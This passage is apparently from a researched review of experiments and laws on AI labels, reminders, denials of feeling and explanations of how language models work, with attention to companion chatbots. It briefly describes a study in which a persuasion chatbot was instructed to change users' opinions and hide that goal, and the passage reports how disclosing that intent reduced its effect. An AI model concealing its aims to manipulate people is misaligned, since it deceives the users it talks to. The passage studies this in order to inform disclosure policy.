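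This is good evidence about a short conversation on public policy. It is weaker evidence about companion chatbots, whose users may be more absorbed in the conversation and feel more emotional presence that a label could reduce. It also concerns chatbots, not AI-written posts in a social media feed, where readers may not know who wrote what. For written messages, though, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2026 study by Gallegos and colleagues in which AI labels did not reduce persuasion either.

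People who see no label don't always know whether a person or an AI wrote the text. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked participants to rate pieces of advice to a friend facing a possible breakup. People had written half of the pieces, and GPT-4 had written the other half. The researchers told some participants that humans had written everything, others that an AI had, and a third group nothing about who wrote the advice.

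Average ratings were lowest with the AI label on all four measures (quality, understanding, shared emotion and motivation to help), for both human and AI texts. Without a label, the averages were within 0.07 points of those with the human label on a five-point scale. Readers who saw no label apparently assumed that a human had written the text. This was a natural assumption, because the researchers had picked the 100 texts that an earlier group of readers had found most human. Here *p* must have been large, whereas in the chatbot experiment it was tiny.

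The AI label still made little difference. It lowered average ratings by at most 0.22 points compared with the human label, and none of its effects were significant at the researchers' strict 1% threshold, though the effect on quality would have been at the usual 5%. The writing itself mattered more, as participants rated the quality of GPT-4's advice 0.44 points higher than that of the human advice, whatever the label. The penalty may have been smaller than in the studies by Rubin and colleagues because participants were judging advice to somebody else, and so had less reason to care whether the adviser felt anything.

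These comparisons also have a weakness. Festor and colleagues excluded 288 people who misremembered what they had been told about the authors in the instructions. This left 268 people with the AI label but only 155 with no label, so the groups may no longer have been alike.

### Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw a card with the same AI badge, but theirs also gave them new information. It stated, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion," named the policy the chatbot would argue for, quoted part of its instructions, and revealed that the chatbot was supposed to hide its goal.

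This *intent disclosure* cut the average change in opinion to 6.3 points, about half that in the other groups. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. Participants argued back more in their heads, found the chatbot more manipulative, and rated it 5 points colder than those who had seen only the AI label, but they did not become angrier. They also thought worse of the campaign, whereas the AI label alone had not affected its reputation.

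The contrast between the two cards helps explain why the AI label did so little. Nearly 98% of those who saw only the label could recall it, so they had not ignored it. The participants' response was also not a fixed habit, because it changed when the longer card told them something new, even though 21% of those who saw that card could not recall what it had disclosed about the chatbot's intent.

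Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding a statement of purpose to the identity label. Their model is the EU's rules on political advertising, which require an advertisement to name its sponsor. They acknowledge that their card combined several pieces of information, so it is unclear which one caused the effect. The effect may also fade as people get used to such notices, and a company could misstate its chatbot's purpose. For a companion chatbot, the closest equivalent would be a notice that the company designed it to keep people talking, but a lonely user might respond to that quite differently from someone being canvassed.

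An intent disclosure may make people see more of a mind in a chatbot. The card described the chatbot as having a "goal", and people who read it agreed more strongly that their partner "was trying to influence my opinion" and that they could tell which strategies it was using. On a seven-point scale that combined such statements, they scored 0.71 points higher than people who had seen only the AI label. Trying to influence somebody involves agency, but participants may have been thinking of the campaign behind the chatbot, or taking the intentional stance because it had become more useful. Either way, they trusted the chatbot less and more readily described it as pursuing an aim.

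### Which experiments measured a mind

Most of these experiments were about warmth, closeness, empathy or persuasion. Their main outcomes did not include whether the partner seemed conscious or whether people believed it was. The table shows how close each experiment came to comparing attributions of mind.

| Experiment | AI label compared with | Main outcomes | Did it compare perceived mind between labels? |
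|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinert and colleagues | Human | Closeness | No |
| Rubin and colleagues | Human | Empathy, support, own emotions | Indirectly, through ratings of shared feeling |
| Yin and colleagues | Human | Feeling heard | No |
| Ho, Hancock and Miner | Human | Benefits of confiding | No |
| Szczuka and colleagues | Human | Closeness, intimate interest | No |
| Reis and colleagues | Human | Empathy, reliability, clarity | No |
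| Ballot and colleagues | Human | Belief in a conspiracy theory | No, it did not measure agency with the human label |
| Festor and colleagues | Human and no label | Quality, empathy | Indirectly, through one item on shared emotion |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No label | Persuasion, warmth, manipulation | No |
| Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues | Human | Disclosure, comfort, agency, experience | Yes |

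Festor and colleagues asked readers whether the author of the advice "seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee". This is close to a question about experience, but a reader could also agree because the author seemed to have been through a breakup. AI-written advice averaged 3.34 with the human label, 3.30 with no label and 3.23 with the AI label, and the label had no significant effect.

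Ballot and colleagues asked people who saw the AI label whether the AI had acted intentionally and could have chosen to respond differently. Those who saw more agency in it were no more persuaded than the others (a correlation of 0.02 among 185 people). Persuasion and perceived mind can evidently vary independently, so finding that a label doesn't change persuasion isn't evidence that it doesn't change how much of a mind people see in the AI.

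The experiment by Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues is the exception in the table. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that 22 adults talked to two partners about their health, work, social life and goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as "Sam", a human research assistant. Both were the same chatbot with the same script. Participants wrote more to Sam, found Sam more comforting, and rated Sam higher on both agency and experience. But they found D12 slightly friendlier and expressed stronger emotions in their answers to it. They trusted the two about equally.

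Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Laban concludes that the introduction itself, rather than a belief that Sam was human, changed their responses. That may be so, but someone who suspects Sam is a chatbot and still sees a one-in-five chance that Sam is a person has a good reason to rate Sam's capacity to feel above D12's. Each participant also rated both partners, and may have guessed that the researchers expected a difference. The names differed too, and "D12" sounds like a piece of equipment. A label might have less effect on how people see a chatbot called Sam that an app openly presents as an AI. With 22 participants, even the direction of the smaller differences is uncertain.

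A larger experiment of the same kind would still be hard to interpret. Participants who believe that Sam is a research assistant and rate Sam as able to feel are reasonably attributing feeling to someone they think is human. The lower rating for D12 shows that people expect less feeling from machines than from people. It does not show that telling people "this is an AI" makes them see less of a mind in something they already take to be an AI. To find that out, researchers would have to compare a label with no label among people who already know they are talking to an AI, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did, and ask them whether the chatbot seems conscious and whether they believe it is.

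## Reminders, denials of feeling and explanations

People who already know they are talking to an AI learn nothing new from a label, and a single label changed little for them. Companies can also repeat the notice during use, add that the AI has no feelings, or explain how it produces its replies. New York and California already require some of these measures for companion chatbots.

### What New York and California require

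New York's law on AI companions (New York State Senate, *Notifications*, 2025) requires operators to tell users that they are "not communicating with a human". The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though once a day is enough, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues.

An earlier bill, New York State Assembly's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025), would also have made companies say that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", in bold capitals if the notice was in writing. The enacted law does not contain this sentence, so companies must remind users what the companion is but need not say anything about its inner life. Some descriptions of the law still include the sentence.

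California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243 of 2025, requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. For users known to be minors, the text in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* requires a reminder at least every three hours that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human" and a suggestion to take a break. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised, would have required reminders for every user.

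In September 2026 California's governor signed a second law, SB 1119. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes the three-hour reminder for minors. From 1 July 2027, companies that let children use a companion chatbot must instead tell the children in suitable language that it is an AI, and repeat this periodically during long sessions. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to a child that it is "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human". Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for only one hour at a time, so a three-hour reminder would never appear.

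Lawmakers seem to expect reminders to work in two ways. The first is by breaking up long sessions. A release from New York's governor, reproduced in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State*, lists reminders under the heading "Interrupt extended use". A message on an unrelated subject might also break up a session. The second is by keeping people aware of what a chatbot is, so that they become less attached to it. If a trial found that reminders reduced use, researchers could separate the two explanations only by including a group whose messages suggested a break without mentioning AI.

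Many users will also never talk long enough in one session to see the notice that repeats every three hours. The people who talked to Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday would have seen New York's opening notice about twenty times in four weeks, but never the three-hour one.

### The argument that reminders could backfire

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, criticised mandatory reminders in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They accept that reminders may help in some situations. But as UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out, they think reminders could strengthen the attachments they are meant to prevent. Their reasoning has four steps:

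1. People in relationships with chatbots already know that the chatbots are not human, and become strongly attached anyway.
2. This knowledge encourages them to confide. They expect that a chatbot, unlike a person, won't judge them, tease them or turn their whole school or workplace against them.
3. Confiding in a companion, human or not, makes people feel closer to it.
4. Reminding people that a chatbot is not human may therefore lead them to confide more and become more attached.

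Studies of users, including many of the Replika and ChatGPT users described earlier, support the first step well. But they show only that knowing a chatbot isn't human doesn't always prevent attachment. Studies of people who are already attached leave out anyone who stopped using a chatbot because it wasn't human, so they can't show how many more people would have become attached if they hadn't known.

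The evidence for the second step is mixed. The YouTube commenter who felt safer with a partner that could not exploit or leave them fits it well. But the meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues found strong support for the view that people disclose as much, on average, to artificial partners as to human ones, and the participants who met "Sam" and "Chatbot D12" wrote more to Sam on average. These results may not apply to people who choose a chatbot because they are afraid to confide in a person.

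For the third step, Campos-Castillo cites decades of research showing that sharing intimate details can strengthen attachment (interview in Higley, 2026, *Ask the expert*). This is consistent with Kleinert and colleagues' finding that closeness grew even with a supposed AI partner.

The conclusion is an inference from these findings, and it is hard to reconcile with the first step. If users know what a chatbot is so well that a reminder cannot weaken their attachment, it is unclear how the same reminder could strengthen it. The reminder might work by making users think about a fact they already know. But they may then feel that their secrets are safe, or feel foolish for having shared them, like the woman who felt "like a loser" after confiding in ChatGPT. The argument does not establish which response would be more common.

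Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminders could cause distress. They point to research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people feel supported by a chatbot but sad that it is not human. Laestadius says reminding isolated people that their only source of support isn't human "may backfire by making them feel even more alone".

Campos-Castillo's most extreme fear is that a reminder could lead someone to consider suicide as a way of joining the chatbot in its own reality. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message. Two teenagers who died had also repeatedly written "I will shift", a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. Campos-Castillo acknowledges that both their chatbot use and their interest in shifting may have come from other distress. These cases are a reason to be careful with vulnerable users,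 but neither account describes a reminder prompting the person to act.

Such a harm would also be hard to detect in an experiment. If a reminder contributed to a crisis in one user out of 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people would most likely include no cases. A trial could measure loneliness or sadness after a reminder to help assess the milder risk, but this would not rule out the severe one.

Neither side therefore has much direct evidence. Higley quotes Campos-Castillo as saying that "there is no clear evidence that these reminders stop people from forming attachments", but the prediction that reminders increase attachment also relies on combining findings from studies of other things. The two researchers call for studies of the wording and timing of reminders, including when companies should pause them to protect a user's mental health. New York's rule leaves companies little room to adjust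 the timing, because they can show a reminder early, before a conversation becomes intense, but cannot delay it beyond three hours. California's term, "periodically", is more flexible.

### Who might benefit from a reminder

Some users do not know, or may forget, what they are talking to. ConnectSafely's *AI Isn’t Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is* cites a 2026 assessment of AI toys by Common Sense Media, which found that young children "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people". The objection that users already know does not apply to these children. A notice could correct their mistake if they understand it, but it may need repeating more than once. California's requirement that the notice suit a child therefore matters at least as much as how often it appears.

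Adults may also lose track in a long conversation. Dohnány and co-authors (2026) propose that a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases can reinforce each other. For example, the user might express a suspicion, become more confident when the chatbot agrees, and then express it more strongly. Dohnány and co-authors think this process can strengthen harmful beliefs, deepen the relationship a user perceives and increase isolation. An interruption might give such a user a chance to step back.

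But a notice that the user "is not communicating with a human" would not contradict every belief that could develop this way. Someone who has come to think that a chatbot is a godlike intelligence, or a new kind of conscious being, agrees that it isn't human. If reminders help these people, it will probably be by interrupting the conversation or prompting a more general doubt.

Pollak and colleagues suggested that a person could start by playing along with a chatbot's character and end up believing in it. Reminders may do more for such a person. A daily notice might help the user keep the character separate from the software, as the end of an episode does for a television viewer. But the user could get so used to the notice that they stop reading it.

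JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a Virginia legislative commission on technology, argues more broadly for acting before the evidence is complete. Sixteen US states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, although there is little general evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm. The commission thinks that the harms some users have suffered justify legislation anyway, and that waiting for conclusive research on social media left people unprotected for too long. It also recommends that legislatures review the effects of any law they pass. Reminders suit that approach because companies could vary the wording and timing between groups of users and let independent researchers compare the results. Reminders might harm isolated users, which is a reason to start with mild wording and monitor those users closely.

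### "As an AI, I don't have feelings"

Reminding users that they are talking to an AI leaves open whether it feels anything. A denial of feeling addresses that question directly, but when the chatbot itself makes the denial, the "I" that Comșa found odd can undermine it. When people say they don't feel angry or sad, we assume they have considered how they feel, and "As an AI, I don't have feelings" has the same form. A user may believe the denial and still come away with a stronger impression that someone is there.

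Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that ordinary grammar adds to this impression. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb "says" casts ChatGPT as a speaker who intends something. A first-person denial casts the chatbot in the same role, even if no one else describes it as a speaker.

In the Korean study, self-reflective passages often made Claude seem more conscious. A long, careful denial is also a passage about internal states, so it might strengthen the impression of consciousness it is meant to weaken. This is still a prediction, because the study did not compare denials with other passages, and participants may have been responding mainly to positive claims.

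A denial is also weak evidence that a program has no feelings, because developers could train a program with feelings to output the same sentence. The user has to decide whether to trust the developers, and someone who already suspects a hidden mind may take the denial as deception, as in the anti-Garland test.

Companies could avoid the first-person problem by putting the denial in a notice outside the conversation. New York's earlier bill did roughly this, since its notice referred to the companion as "it". But the notice said only that the companion was unable to feel *human* emotion, and a user can agree with that and still think it has emotions of some other kind. "This program has no feelings" would be clearer, though it takes a position on a question that philosophers and some scientists still dispute.

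California's SB 1119 requires companies to prevent chatbots from claiming consciousness or emotion in conversations with children, but it doesn't require denials. A chatbot could comply by not discussing its inner life. The experiments with Cure and the warm versions of Llama give this approach some support, because people attributed more feeling or consciousness to AI when its replies included such claims. Leaving them out removes a cue without adding a sentence that starts with "I", as a denial would. But neither experiment tested a denial, and denying feelings may not have the opposite effect of claiming them.

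### Making replies less human-like

It is unclear how far companies would have to go, because replies can suggest a mind without mentioning feelings. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) listed ways to make chatbot output less human-like. They began with 20 papers and found nine kinds of change, including removing "I", using mechanical terms such as "process" or "compute", and stating that the system is not human.

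Eleven of the papers proposed changes to a system's output, but only five of those had tested whether the changes reduced anthropomorphism. Most of the proposals are therefore based on what seems likely to work. Some also conflict with each other. One recommendation is to avoid "I", while another is to print a disclosure that uses it, "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions".

Cheng and colleagues also showed 350 people in the United States real or realistic chatbot replies. The participants highlighted anything that seemed human-like and rewrote the reply to make it less so. Two people assessed each of the 700 replies, and at least one of them found human-like behaviour in about 80% of the replies. They noticed apparent feelings or opinions in 46%, social skills in 42%, cognitive abilities in 40% and a sense of self in 38%.

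Asking participants to look for human-like wording probably led them to find more of it than they would in ordinary use. Still, their choices show how many cues a developer might need to remove. Some thought that "maybe", and even "Confidence: 100%", suggested a mind weighing its answer. "I'm sorry" can suggest emotion, empathy and a sense of self at once. A developer rewriting "I totally get it! How does it make you feel?" might have to remove the pronoun, the claim to understand, and the question.

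A rewrite reflects what its writer thinks will seem less human, but another reader may respond differently. Someone who asks for emotional support may also find a reply without sympathy less helpful, and replies that never express uncertainty may mislead people about how reliable the chatbot is. If "maybe" makes a chatbot seem to think, removing it could make people less likely to see a mind in the chatbot, but also make its errors harder to notice.

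### Explaining language models in five minutes

Weizenbaum thought that explaining a program in plain language would make its magic crumble away. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested several short descriptions of modern models, including one that explained how the models work.

In November 2024, the researchers assigned 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were each under five minutes long, with similar introductions and endings. The *machine* video explained that a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and then selects one, so it may complete "My favorite summer activity is going to the…" with "beach" or "mountains". The *tool* video gave examples of uses and advice on writing requests. The *companion* video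 presented models as social partners and compared talking to one with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

Everyone then rated language models on 40 capacities, such as having intentions, remembering and feeling tired, from 1 ("not at all capable") to 7 ("highly capable"). Factor analysis grouped the capacities into cognitive, emotional and physiological ones. The table compares the people who saw the companion video with everyone else.

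| Capacities | Companion video | The other three groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 | 0.36 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 | 0.53 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 | 0.53 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 | 0.02 |

The size of the overall effect follows from the confidence intervals. For the 117 people who saw the companion video, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 0.15. Dividing 0.15 by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.077, and multiplying that by √117 gives a standard deviation of about 0.83. The difference of 0.36 is therefore about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The companion video made people more willing to attribute emotional capacities, but their average was still far below the scale's midpoint.

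Part of the effect may come from the instructions. Chen and colleagues asked people who had seen a video to base their ratings on their own experience and on what they had just learned. Someone who had heard that a model is like a caring friend may have repeated that claim as requested. The difference remained after the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video mentioned, which suggests that viewers also drew further conclusions. But they might still have been rating what the video implied rather than what they believed.

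### Why the machine video did not lower the ratings

The machine and tool videos did not reliably change the mental capacities people attributed to language models. For emotional and physiological capacities, this may be a *floor effect*, where scores are already so low that they can hardly fall. People outside the companion group gave emotional capacities an average of 1.62, so even a perfectly persuasive explanation could have lowered that average by only 0.62 points. It could have lowered the average for physiological capacities by at most 0.12 points.

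A floor effect cannot explain the result for cognitive capacities, because their average rating of 4.47 could have fallen much further. The content of the machine video is a better explanation. Viewers learned how a model predicts words, but the narrator never said that a model cannot reason or know things. The script also described the mechanism in mental terms, with a stage of "context understanding" and a process that helps the model "pay attention" to clues. "Paying attention" was also one of the capacities that people later rated.

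The experiment could also have missed a small reduction. With about 117 people in each group, it had less than a 50% chance of detecting a drop of 0.2 points on the full set of 40 capacities. It is therefore good evidence that this video did not have a large effect, but weak evidence that explanations in general do nothing.

The study also tested people who mostly saw little feeling in AI to begin with. More than three-quarters had never heard of Replika, and only 8% used ChatGPT more than twice a week. A committed Replika user who thinks the chatbot has emotions could start with much higher ratings, which would leave room for an explanation to lower them. Testing this would require recruiting such users, or showing the machine video to people who had already watched the companion video.

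An explanation may also have to warn users that fluency is not a sign of consciousness. Comșa's draft includes this warning, whereas the machine video left viewers to draw that conclusion themselves. The Korean results suggest that understanding the mechanism is not enough to make people draw it.

Language models are also harder to explain than ELIZA, whose replies a reader could trace rule by rule. The machine video showed how a model might choose "beach", but nobody could use it to work out why ChatGPT gave particular advice about a divorce. JCOTS notes that even developers often cannot trace how a model produced a specific output.

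Freire and colleagues expect some of the impression of a mind to persist whatever explanation people are given. They call seeing a mind in fluent text *linguistic pareidolia*, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud. Chen and colleagues asked people what they believed models are capable of, so the ratings would not show whether an explanation changed how conscious a chatbot seems during a conversation.

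### What explanations and experience did change

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and a shorter list of ten capacities. The companion video again raised the ratings, and the other videos did not lower them. This time, participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a supposed AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers contained contradictions, such as the claims that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there is completely banned.

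Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and this hardly depended on which video they had watched. But people who had seen the machine video agreed with only 57% of contradictory answers, compared with 62% for participants as a whole. They agreed with slightly more of the consistent answers than average (87% against 85%), so they had not become suspicious of everything. The explanation seems to have improved how people used the system without making them attribute less of a mind to it.

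Using Theta may have affected those attributions more than the machine video did. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated Theta's cognitive capacities before the questions gave an average of 5.83, and those who rated them afterwards gave 5.41. In the tool group, the averages were 5.33 and 4.79. Ratings of emotional capacities did not change. The lower cognitive ratings fit Weizenbaum's later idea that a program should reveal its misunderstandings, since participants had just seen Theta contradict itself. However, there was no significant effect across all four groups, and the result for the companion group only just reached significance, so the finding needs another test before anyone relies on it.

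Cognitive ratings on the same ten-item list were also lower in 2025 (5.22) than in 2024 (5.58), while emotional ratings stayed about the same. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. The researchers had also switched from selecting participants by self-reported knowledge of AI to selecting them by how often they used it, so the two samples may have differed from the start.

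### Telling users about an AI's motives

Other statements describe what an AI is trying to do. Chen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues on priming, which means giving people an idea that may influence how they interpret what follows. The experiment found that beliefs about an AI's motives, such as whether it is caring, can make the AI seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

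This result is about emotional presence, not belief that the AI is conscious. It complements Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result for intent disclosure, because both statements gave people a new reason to interpret the replies differently.

Advertising can prime users in the same way. One of Chen and colleagues' examples of companion language comes from Replika's website, which offers a companion "who cares" and is "always on your side". Someone who reads this before installing the app learns about the chatbot's supposed motives before seeing any notice about what it is. A realistic test of reminders or explanations would show people that advertisement, let them use the chatbot for several weeks, and then compare those who received the disclosure with those who did not.
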